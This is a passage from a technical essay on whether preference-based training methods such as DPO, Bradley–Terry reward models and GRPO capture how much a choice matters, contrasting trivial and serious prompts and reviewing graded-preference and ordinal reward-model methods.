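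The researchers then changed DPO so that the gap between two answers had to match the stated amount, and called the result cardinal DPO. On pairs held out from training, its squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower than ordinary DPO's. They take this as evidence that the amounts contain information that the ranking of the answers does not. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, because ordinary DPO was not trained on the amounts, so even the typical size of its predictions could easily be wrong.

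They also found that the amounts cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution would, and count this against the Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence, because the model specifies only how the chance of a choice depends on the gap and allows any mix of large and small gaps across pairs.

A more serious doubt is whether the amounts measure stakes at all. One annotator put a high price on avoiding the "#NAME?" answer, which was useless but harmless. The paper's low-value example, at 0.13, compares two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family", so it too can be read as a judgement of answer quality. Stated amounts are also prone to scope insensitivity.

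Three experiments tested whether the amounts improve training. The most direct one used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. Cardinal DPO and ordinary DPO then each set the balance between the two models from the annotator's judgements of the separate prompts. Cardinal DPO favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases and ordinary DPO in 83%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where cardinal DPO was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (These two figures add up to more than 100% because some annotators liked both models equally.) Knowing the amounts clearly helped, but both methods favoured the same model in 88% of cases.

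In a simulation, researchers scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback with an existing reward model and treated those scores as the truth. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on either the winner of each pair (ordinary DPO) or the exact difference in score (cardinal DPO). Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large differences. This shows that accurate score differences are valuable to a developer who has them, but it is no evidence that people can supply them.

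With the annotators' real amounts, most of the differences were small:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the answers differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality | 3.8% | 5.9% |

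The pattern fits the claim that ordinary DPO puts too much weight on style and too little on substance. But several of these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper reports no margins of error. The results also depend on $\beta$, which was 0.1 here. At 0.01, cardinal DPO led by 65% to 50% on the first measure, and at 0.25 the methods tied at 34%.

In this table, "importance" means how much the difference in quality between two answers matters, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, rated from negligible to crucial. Even a low-stakes request, such as one for a joke, could get a high rating if one of the answers was blank. None of the three experiments varied the stakes separately from the quality of the answers, so they support collecting preference strength but don't show that models trained on wins misjudge stakes.

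### What a model learns about stakes elsewhere

Training provides other information about stakes, contrary to the argument's premise. A base model has learned from a large amount of text in which people treat heart attacks as emergencies and puns as jokes. The preference data also contain the answers, and the winning answer to the chest-pain message tells the user to call an ambulance at once. A model that learns to write such answers learns to respond with urgency, even though that answer's label is the same single win that the pirate joke received.

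Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give a formula that shows how this happens. Let $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ be how often answer $y$ appears among the chosen answers to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l(y \mid x)$ how often it appears among the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO penalty satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

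Training makes an answer more likely if it is more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. Suppose the advice to call an ambulance appears nine times as often among the chosen answers. With $\beta = 1$, its weight relative to the starting model grows ninefold. If the advice is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and its weight does not grow. The model therefore learns urgency from a pair only when the rejected answer lacks the urgency of the chosen one.

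In experiments, Pan and colleagues found that better chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. When they kept good chosen answers fixed and let the model generate the rejected ones as it trained, DPO was essentially the same as imitating the chosen answers. These results are reassuring only if the chosen answers are good, and many chosen answers in Anthropic's harmlessness data were harmful.

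Before preference training, most models also go through supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to imitate example answers. Bhatia and colleagues followed several open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages, using 550 questions on 11 contested topics to track the positions they took. Supervised fine-tuning changed these positions quickly, and later training on standard preference data mostly left them in place. The researchers call the later changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised the probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27.

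They then built preference data in which the two answers took opposite positions. Training on these data with DPO strongly amplified the winning position when the model already leaned towards it, but otherwise moved the model only partway towards it. Preference training can therefore change a model's values when the answers differ in values. The same may be true of urgency and caution, although a sense of stakes is different from a political position.

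There is similar evidence from much larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. Google DeepMind cautions that this may not apply to other model families.

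Even so, preference data can influence a model indirectly, because the examples for supervised fine-tuning often come from older models. The answers in WildChat, one of the datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. If that tuning had distorted GPT-3.5's sense of stakes, a newer model could inherit the distortion by imitating its answers.

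The premise still holds in a weaker form. The labels add nothing to what the model has already learned about how much one prompt matters compared with another. Experiments are needed to determine whether training that counts every win equally weakens what the model has learned.

### When prompts compete

Even equal weights would do no harm if a model never had to sacrifice one prompt for another. Let $w_x$ be the true importance of prompt $x$ and $R_x$ the average reward of the model's answers to it. A developer wants to maximise

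$$\sum_x w_x R_x$$

If the model can change its answers to each prompt independently, the sum is highest when every $R_x$ is as high as possible, whatever the weights are. A developer who gives equal weight to prompts about jokes and heart attacks would then end up with the same model as one who gives more weight to those about heart attacks.

However, the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point makes the reward gap matter even for a single prompt. The ideal tuned model multiplies the starting odds of the better answer over the worse one by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the odds start even and $\beta = 1$, the model would still give the misspelt answer from the earlier table 5% of the time and the less popular treatment in the dilemma 40% of the time, the same rates at which annotators chose them. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 40% falls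 below 2%. Mistaking agreement for importance can therefore do harm even when prompts don't compete, but mainly when the penalty is strong.

Some evidence suggests that prompts compete. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but it rose for 27% of the prompts. They interpret this as the model trading worse performance on some prompts for better performance on others. Noisy labels could produce the same result, and we can't tell from the figure whether the prompts whose loss rose were the serious ones.

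Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that training on the hardest pairs in a preference dataset made models worse overall. Reversing the labels on these pairs didn't help, so mislabelling was probably not the main cause. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, which suggests the problem is limited capacity. If so, competition for capacity should ease as models grow, though the models tested were all far smaller than the leading ones.

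Zhao and colleagues analyse the effects of limited capacity theoretically, treating prompts as voters and the model's strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step, as candidates. In their simplest example, a model can't distinguish three prompts and has to use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A is best on two prompts and worst on the third, while strategy C is second-best on all three. RLHF here works like an election that awards 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so A wins by 4 points to 3. But C is better overall if it is only slightly worse than A on two prompts and much better on the third.

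They also prove that for every pretrained model and every method based on ordinal data, some bad case of this kind exists, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors. In that case, the best achievable model outperforms the one the method finds by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The proof assumes far more possible prompts than the model has strategies or ways of telling prompts apart. It covers only the worst case and does not estimate the usual loss. A few judgements of size, such as flags on especially bad answers, would keep the loss within a fixed factor.

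This analysis suggests that counting wins equally is most likely to do damage when prompts look alike but differ in stakes, such as one about mixing vinegar with baking soda and one about mixing it with bleach. These are harder for a model to separate than a pirate joke and a message about chest pain, which look so different that a capable model can easily learn to treat them differently.

Leaving out stakes can also distort a model's general habits, which affect its answers to many prompts at once. Suppose 5 prompts in 100 are serious and the model can't tell which. Double-checking prevents 100 units of harm on each serious prompt but makes each of the other 95 answers 0.2 units worse. It loses 95 comparisons and wins 5, even though it prevents 500 units of harm in total and causes only 19.

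Zhao and colleagues found a preference of this kind in an experiment on 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. For each question, they selected two correct answers, one in which the model had gone back over its work and one in which it hadn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, chose the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Each choice is reasonable by itself, since both answers were correct and one was shorter. But a model trained on these choices may also check its work less often when it has made a mistake.

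## How training weights a trivial pair and a serious one

A reward model learns in small steps, and each preference pair pushes its scores in some direction. The size of the push follows from the Bradley–Terry penalty. Write $d = r_w - r_l$ for the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. The penalty for one pair, and its slope as the gap changes, are

$$L = -\log \sigma(d) = \log\left(1 + e^{-d}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{d}} = -\left(1-\sigma(d)\right)$$

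The gap depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside it, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\left(1-\sigma(d)\right)\,\nabla_\theta\left(r_w - r_l\right)$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The factor $1-\sigma(d)$ weights the pair and equals the probability the model currently gives to the choice the annotator didn't make.

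| Reward gap before the step | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|
| −3 (model strongly prefers the rejected answer) | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.73 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 (model strongly prefers the chosen answer) | 0.05 |

A pair's weight depends on how wrong the model is about it, regardless of the stakes. If the model ranks the two chest-pain answers correctly by 3 points but ranks the pirate jokes incorrectly by 1 point, the jokes get about 15 times the weight. That is often sensible, since a pair the model already gets right needs little correction. But when the model is equally wrong about both pairs, they get equal weight. The same holds for DPO, where the gap comes from the implied scores and the constant $\beta$ multiplies every pair's gradient equally.

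### Ten serious pairs in a thousand

Suppose a dataset has 990 trivial pairs and 10 serious ones, and the model starts with a gap of 0 on all of them. Each pair then has a weight of 0.5, so the serious pairs supply 5 of the total 500, or 1%. If a serious pair mattered 1,000 times as much as a trivial one, weighting by stakes would raise the serious pairs' share to 91%.

The serious pairs' 1% share of the total weight changes during training. If the model learns the trivial pairs first and reaches a gap of 3 on them, their combined weight falls from 495 to about 47, and the serious pairs, still at a gap of 0, supply nearly 10% of the total. Disagreement among annotators can prevent this shift. When they split 60 to 40 over a certain kind of joke, the best-fitting gap is only 0.41, and the average weight of those pairs stays at 0.48 unless the model memorises individual labels. The conflicting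 labels push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel, but they still add noise to every step.

The harm from a 1% share of serious pairs depends on whether the model can tell them apart from the trivial ones. Suppose it can, and nothing it learns about jokes affects its scores for chest pain. Plain gradient descent then eventually reaches any given score gap on the serious pairs, but it needs 99 times as many steps as it does on the trivial ones.

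Now suppose the model can't tell trivial pairs from serious ones, and that an answer with a warning loses in all 990 trivial pairs and wins in all 10 serious ones. The model has to give the warning a single value, and the best fit is $\ln(10/990)$, or about −4.6. It therefore penalizes the warning heavily on every prompt, including those that need it. Each serious pair would have to count 99 times as much as a trivial one to bring the value up to 0.

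Real reward models share parameters across prompts, but their scores can also depend on what a prompt is about, so they fall between these cases. Developers can also change the shares by repeating serious pairs or sampling them more often, but they have to identify those pairs first.

### When two answers look alike to the model

The gradient has a second factor, $\nabla_\theta(r_w - r_l)$, which also varies from pair to pair. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation $h$, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. For the parameters of that layer, the size of the push is exactly

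$$\left(1-\sigma(d)\right)\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where the second term is the distance between the two answers' representations. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that under a smoothness assumption the same distance also limits the push on the rest of the model. Among pairs on which a model was about equally wrong, they measured larger updates for those whose answers lay further apart.

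They then compared task categories in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Pairs about safety or ordinary chat tended to lie far apart, while reasoning pairs lay close together and got the weakest updates. In a typical safety pair, one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In a reasoning pair, two pieces of code may be nearly identical, but a logical error makes one useless.

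Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's penalty by the ratio of the average distance in recent batches to that pair's own distance, so close pairs gain weight and distant pairs lose it. The researchers trained two small models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each and measured how often the resulting reward models picked the better answer.

| Model and training data | Reasoning, standard | Reasoning, NormBT | Safety, standard | Safety, NormBT |
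|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7% | 76.9% | 81.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5% | 80.7% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1% | 74.6% | 89.9% | 88.8% |

Reasoning improved by 3 to 8 points in every case, while safety hardly changed on average. Without the running average, the first model's reasoning score fell to 65%, well below the standard method's.

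It is hard to say whether serious pairs gain or lose from the effect of distance. Advice to call an ambulance and advice to rest until morning differ in almost every sentence, so the standard method probably gives that pair a strong push. But many dangerous errors change only a few characters. Two answers about a child's medicine may be identical apart from a decimal point in the dose. That pair would probably get a weak push, like the faulty code. Xie and colleagues sort pairs by task, and nobody seems to have sorted them by stakes. The safety category is a poor substitute, because many of its pairs are about whether to refuse a request. A direct test would measure the distances for pairs that match in length and wording and differ only in the seriousness of the error.

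NormBT also wouldn't make training sensitive to stakes. It removes an accidental source of unequal weight and brings each pair's weight closer to $1-\sigma(d)$, which is the same for a joke and an emergency with the same $d$.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Many developers tune the language model against these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It processes each prompt as follows:

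1. The language model writes a group of answers to the prompt, often eight.
2. A reward model, or an automatic checker for tasks such as mathematics, gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.
5. It makes answers with a positive result more probable and answers with a negative result less probable, in proportion to its size.

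The number that comes out of step 4 is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a reward model's scores reflect the stakes of each prompt. It gives a good joke 1 point and a bad one 0, and it gives good advice about chest pain 100 points and bad advice 0. The language model writes four answers to each prompt, two good and two bad.

| Prompt | Rewards | After subtracting the mean | After dividing as well |
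|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate joke | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Chest pain | 100, 100, 0, 0 | +50, +50, −50, −50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

The two prompts end up with identical advantages, so the hundredfold difference is gone before the language model learns anything from it. (Some software uses a slightly different standard deviation, which changes the 1s but leaves the two rows equal.)

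The division keeps the relative spacing of the rewards within a group, so an answer that is far worse than the others still stands out. But Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two answers per prompt, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

GRPO loses information about stakes when it divides each prompt's rewards by a different number, not when it subtracts the mean. Whitfill and Slocum's result about equivalent scores allows a separate constant for each prompt but requires all prompts to share a common unit, which the division removes. A developer could collect perfect cardinal feedback, train a perfect reward model on it, and still lose the information at this step.

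The closest experimental parallel comes from forecasting. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give probabilities for real events and rewarded it for how well they matched what happened. They prove that in large groups, dividing rewards by their spread shifts the probability the model learns to report. In effect, this divides each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs. If an event has a 20% chance, and the rewards spread twice as widely when it happens as when it doesn't, the model learns to report about 11%, because the outcome in which more depends on the forecast counts for less.

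Ye and colleagues trained with and without the division. The division made the model's probabilities steadily worse, but the model picked the most likely outcome about as often either way, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the damage.

### Training without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a version that leaves out the division by the standard deviation and a separate adjustment for length. In the example above, the advantages would stay at ±0.5 for the joke and ±50 for the chest pain. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, also describes subtracting the group's mean from reward-model scores without dividing by the standard deviation.

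Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation for a reason unrelated to stakes. When a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation is small on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, so dividing by it inflates the updates from those questions.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, set out what each version maximises under such rewards. Let $p_x$ be the model's success rate on prompt $x$. With large groups,

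$$\text{GRPO: the average of } 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_x}, \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: the average of } p_x$$

Under Dr. GRPO, a one-percentage-point gain in success rate counts the same on every prompt. GRPO weights that gain in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p_x(1-p_x)}$, where $p_x$ is the success rate on the prompt. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Bay and Yearick applied both weightings to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates for one model. Problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO, compared with 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%.

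The weight GRPO gives a prompt depends on its difficulty rather than its stakes, so GRPO could favour serious prompts by accident. If a model already gives safe advice about chest pain 95% of the time, GRPO gives a further improvement 2.3 times as much weight as one on a prompt with a 50% success rate. But it would do the same for a joke format that the model has nearly mastered.

Both versions have trouble with rare failures. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about chest pain once in 1,000 answers. With groups of eight, more than 99% of the groups will contain no dangerous answer, so training will seldom correct the fault, however serious it is. Dropping the division still allows a large penalty to have its full effect when a dangerous answer appears.

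The case for removing the division also applies to rewards other than 1 and 0. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that standardised GRPO doesn't generally follow the gradient of the expected reward. The paper proposes a way to rescale rewards to change how much training concentrates on different prompts, and finds that the rescaling still works if GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A deliberate weight for stakes should still work for the same reason.

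### Why developers normalise anyway

The division is meant to make prompts comparable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard explanation, that dividing makes advantages "scale-invariant across prompts with different reward ranges". Without it, a few prompts with large rewards could dominate training.

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this trade-off long before language models. DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones. Such an agent learns to score often rather than highly. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) replaced clipping with Pop-Art, which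 rescales what the agent learns to predict. In Time Pilot, the agent then learned to go quickly for a mothership worth many points. Without clipping or Pop-Art, typical update sizes differed by more than a millionfold across the games.

For language models, the measured benefits of dividing by the standard deviation are mixed. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division works as an adaptive step size, because training can safely take larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary less. On mathematics problems, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation gave the best results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For a model with 7 billion, they found no statistically significant difference between the methods. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with one reward for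 correct calls and one for correct formatting. Without the division, the model did as well on correctness but did not learn the format reliably.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make training less stable. If eight answers score almost the same, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the small differences between them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that this amplifies noise on prompts where rewards barely vary. If all eight answers to the chest-pain message say to call an ambulance and differ only in formatting, GRPO scales those differences up to the same size as the difference between advising an ambulance and advising a night's rest.

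A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *Part I* (2025) found this more robust than dividing by each group's own standard deviation when training models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. It would also preserve the difference in stakes, because the rewards for every prompt in the batch are divided by the same number. In a batch of the joke and chest-pain groups above, the advantages would be about ±0.01 and ±1.2, still a hundredfold apart, so the model would learn very little about jokes from that batch.

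Preserving the size of reward differences helps only if they reflect the stakes. In an ordinary reward model, these differences reflect how much annotators agree more than how important the choice is, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation may remove misleading information about stakes.

Equal weighting also doesn't imply that the trained model misjudges stakes. An advantage of +1 still makes the ambulance advice more likely, and with enough training steps the model may give it almost every time, while also telling better jokes. In the formulas, stakes don't set the size of the updates, but the model can still learn about stakes from the text it trains on.

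## Adding preference strength to reward models, and calibrating them

Several research groups have tried to give reward gaps more sensible sizes by collecting ratings of preference strength and building them into the reward model. Others have calibrated reward models against votes. Whether these methods improve a model's sense of stakes depends on whether the added signal measures how much better one answer is than the other or how serious the choice is.

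### Two meanings of calibration

A reward model is calibrated to frequencies if people choose the higher-scoring answer as often as the gap between the two scores implies. For example, answers with a predicted 80% chance of being preferred should be chosen about 80% of the time. A reward model is calibrated to magnitudes if a gap twice as large means a difference that matters twice as much. The check by Bai and colleagues described earlier tested only calibration to frequencies.

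An invented example shows how a reward model can pass the first test and fail the second. One pair contains two pirate jokes, and the other contains two answers about a child's medicine that differ only in a decimal point, which many annotators overlook.

| Pair | People who choose the better answer | Reward gap | Predicted share | Harm from the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate jokes | 88 of 100 | 2 | 88% | 1 unit |
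| Medicine doses | 73 of 100 | 1 | 73% | 10,000 units |

Both predictions are exactly right, but the gap between the jokes is twice the gap between the doses, even though the choice of dose matters 10,000 times as much. Collecting more votes wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the votes perfectly. Changing the gaps to match the harm would make the predictions wrong. If the jokes kept their gap of 2, the doses would need a gap of 20,000, which implies that practically nobody picks the wrong dose.

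### Building grades into the penalty

Suppose annotators mark the winning answer as slightly better, better or much better, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. As before, $d$ is the reward gap between the winner and the loser. Developers have changed the Bradley–Terry penalty, $-\log\sigma(d)$, in three main ways:

$$\text{Margin: } -\log\sigma(d-m) \qquad \text{Scaled: } -m\log\sigma(d)$$

$$\text{Soft label: } -p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$$

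Meta introduced the margin for Llama 2 in 2023. According to *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades, the lowest being "negligibly better". Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled version with their HelpSteer2-Preference data. In the soft-label version, the developer assigns each grade a target probability $p$, for example 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for the top grade.

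The table gives the push that each version applies to the reward gap, with these values of $m$ and $p$.

| Penalty | Slightly better, gap 0 | Much better, gap 0 | Slightly better, gap 3 | Much better, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Scaled | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Soft label | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

With a margin, training keeps pushing the reward gap for a "much better" pair wider until it is well above 3. Scaling the loss has the same effect as repeating that pair three times in the data. A soft label $p$ sets a specific target for the gap, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.10 for "slightly better" and 2.94 for "much better", and training narrows the gap if it exceeds that target.

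Scaling can also change which answer wins, because it lets a strong minority preference outweigh a slight majority one. Suppose that in 60 of 100 similar comparisons people slightly prefer a breezy answer, and in the other 40 they find a cautious one much better. Plain training, which counts only wins, scores the breezy answer 0.41 higher. If scaling gives each strong preference three times the weight of a slight one, the totals become 120 for the cautious answer and 60 for the breezy one, and the cautious answer scores 0.69 higher.

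Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with each version on the same pairs. On RewardBench, the plain and margin versions both scored 91.5 and the scaled version scored 92.7. Both graded versions beat the plain one on safety (94.6 for margin and 93.2 for scaled, against 90.5) but did worse on reasoning (94.8 and 96.0, against 97.9).

They then built the same three penalties into DPO. The resulting language models scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the grades made no detectable difference there. RewardBench only measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher, so a gain on it is evidence of better ordering but little evidence that the gaps between scores are the right size.

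### What "much better" measures

HelpSteer2-Preference instructs annotators to prioritize following the prompt, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They should rate an answer as much better if only that answer is correct or only that answer follows all the instructions. Major differences in readability and formatting also justify this rating.

In the worked example for that grade, the user asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emissions, labeled with lower-case letters starting from D. The losing answer used capital letters and also got its facts about respiration wrong. That pair receives a 3. A pair in which one answer advises calling an ambulance and the other advises resting until morning would also receive a 3, the highest grade on the scale.

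The grades therefore measure the gap in answer quality, and the data support this. Annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the two ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of the pairs with a strong preference.

Cleaning the data may remove some serious cases. Annotators agreed only moderately on the direction and strength of a preference, scoring 0.489 where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues dropped tasks whose grades were widely spread or averaged about zero, which raised agreement to 0.878. This removes careless labels, but it would also remove a medical dilemma that thoughtful annotators strongly disagreed about.

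Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, derive the soft label from a numerical difference in quality:

$$p = \sigma(\gamma\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two answers' ratings, and $\gamma$ is a constant that the researchers tune for accuracy on held-out data. The best-fitting reward gap is exactly $\gamma m$, so tripling the difference in ratings triples the gap. The reward gap is therefore calibrated to magnitude, but only to the magnitude of the difference in rated quality.

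Their example shows the limitation. The prompt asks for an acrostic poem on "ABC". One answer is rated 10, and another, whose lines don't begin with the right letters, is rated 1. The target for that pair is 0.95. When the answer rated 10 is paired with a competent poem rated 7, the target is about 0.7. Neither choice has serious consequences. If a judge rated two answers about chest pain 10 and 7, the target would also be about 0.7, however much the worse answer might harm the patient.

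Margin matching seems to help with noisy data. Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Reddit comparisons, using net upvotes as the measure of quality. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, ordinary DPO lowered the model's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while margin matching raised it to 7.23. When they used GPT-4's ratings instead of upvotes, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 7.40 and margin matching at 7.53. They also tested the models trained on GPT-4's ratings as judges of answers, and the margin-matched model was better than the DPO model on reasoning but slightly worse on safety (71.1% against 73.7%). Upvotes are an even poorer guide to stakes than ratings are, since a good joke can easily get more upvotes than sound medical advice.

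### Learning where the grades begin and end

The margins and target probabilities above are guesses by the developer. Afsharrad and colleagues estimate the boundaries between grades from the data instead, with a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. Thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$ divide the possible reward gaps into ranges, and the chance that an annotator gives the winning answer grade $k$ is

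$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-d) - \sigma(\zeta_k-d)$$

where the threshold above the top grade is infinite. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5 and the reward gap is 3. The model then gives "much better" a chance of 38%, "better" 44% and "slightly better" 11%. The small remainder goes to a tie or a win for the other answer. Training adjusts the scores and the thresholds together to make the observed grades as likely as possible.

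The researchers tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two datasets and two benchmarks. Their best version had the highest average in 7 of the 12 combinations. It was clearly better at predicting the grades themselves. On 448 held-out pairs, it got the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Fitting thresholds to an already trained margin, scaled or soft-label model achieved at best 16% and 49%.

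They also report that their model's mistakes were much milder, with an average score gap of 0.50 on wrongly ranked pairs, compared with 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. Part of this difference may reflect a smaller scale. Without a penalty on large thresholds, training can keep improving the fit by inflating all the scores and thresholds together, so the penalty helps set the scale. A fair comparison would divide each model's errors by its typical score gap.

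Another of their tests suggests that benchmark scores depend little on the grades. When they shifted labels by one grade, including every label in some runs, the RewardBench average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean data. The thresholds compensated for the shift, as intended, but this also means that a reward model can do well on RewardBench after learning from grades that are all slightly wrong.

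Ordinal regression predicts annotators' grades more faithfully, but it doesn't change what the grades mean. If the guidelines define "much better" by correctness and formatting, the model learns how large a difference in correctness and formatting counts as "much better".

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that rates single answers, rather than pairs, on the same fixed scale, giving each answer a probability for every rating. The chance that one answer beats another is the chance that a rating drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. In some of the training data, answers are labeled good, normal or bad to show which part of the scale they belong in. These labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

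Ratings of this kind are comparable across prompts, while ordinary Bradley–Terry scores may not be. But like HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, they can span the whole scale for both jokes and medical advice. If training then uses the ratings as rewards, going from the worst joke to the best raises the reward as much as going from the worst medical advice to the best.

### Ranking pairs by strength

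*ResponseRank* relies only on which preferences are stronger than others, not on numerical strengths. Evidence of relative strength can include how quickly an annotator chose, whether the annotator called the preference slight or clear, or how many annotators agreed. A quick choice often indicates a strong preference, but people differ in speed, so a slow reader may take longer over an obvious choice (20 seconds, say) than a fast reader takes over a close one (5 seconds).

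The method therefore groups pairs for which the signal should mean roughly the same thing, such as all the choices by one annotator, and ranks pairs only within each group. Grouping by length can also help, because long texts take longer to read. Within a group, the method assumes that a stronger signal goes with a stronger preference, but makes no assumption about how much stronger.

Training then fits reward gaps to the rankings. If $d_i$ is the gap for pair $i$, the model's probability that pair $j$ comes next, out of those not yet ranked, is

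$$\frac{e^{d_j}}{1+\sum_i e^{d_i}}$$

The 1 stands for an imaginary pair with a gap of zero, which always comes last in the ranking. This keeps the winner's score above the loser's, since a pair with a negative gap would probably rank below the imaginary one. With only one real pair in the group, the expression becomes $e^{d}/(1+e^{d})$, the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability.

To check whether a model has learned strength and not just order, the paper introduces the Pearson distance correlation. Let $u$ be the true value of an answer and $\hat{u}$ the model's score. For randomly drawn pairs of answers, the metric is

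$$\text{corr}\left(\,|u(y)-u(y')|,\ |\hat{u}(y)-\hat{u}(y')|\,\right)$$

A value of 1 means the learned distances follow the true distances perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The absolute values remove the direction of each preference, so a model can score well even if it gets some winners wrong. This comes close to testing calibration to magnitudes, but computing it exactly requires the true values, which real preference data don't include. In simulations where the researchers knew the true values, ResponseRank matched the plain method with 61–83% of the data.

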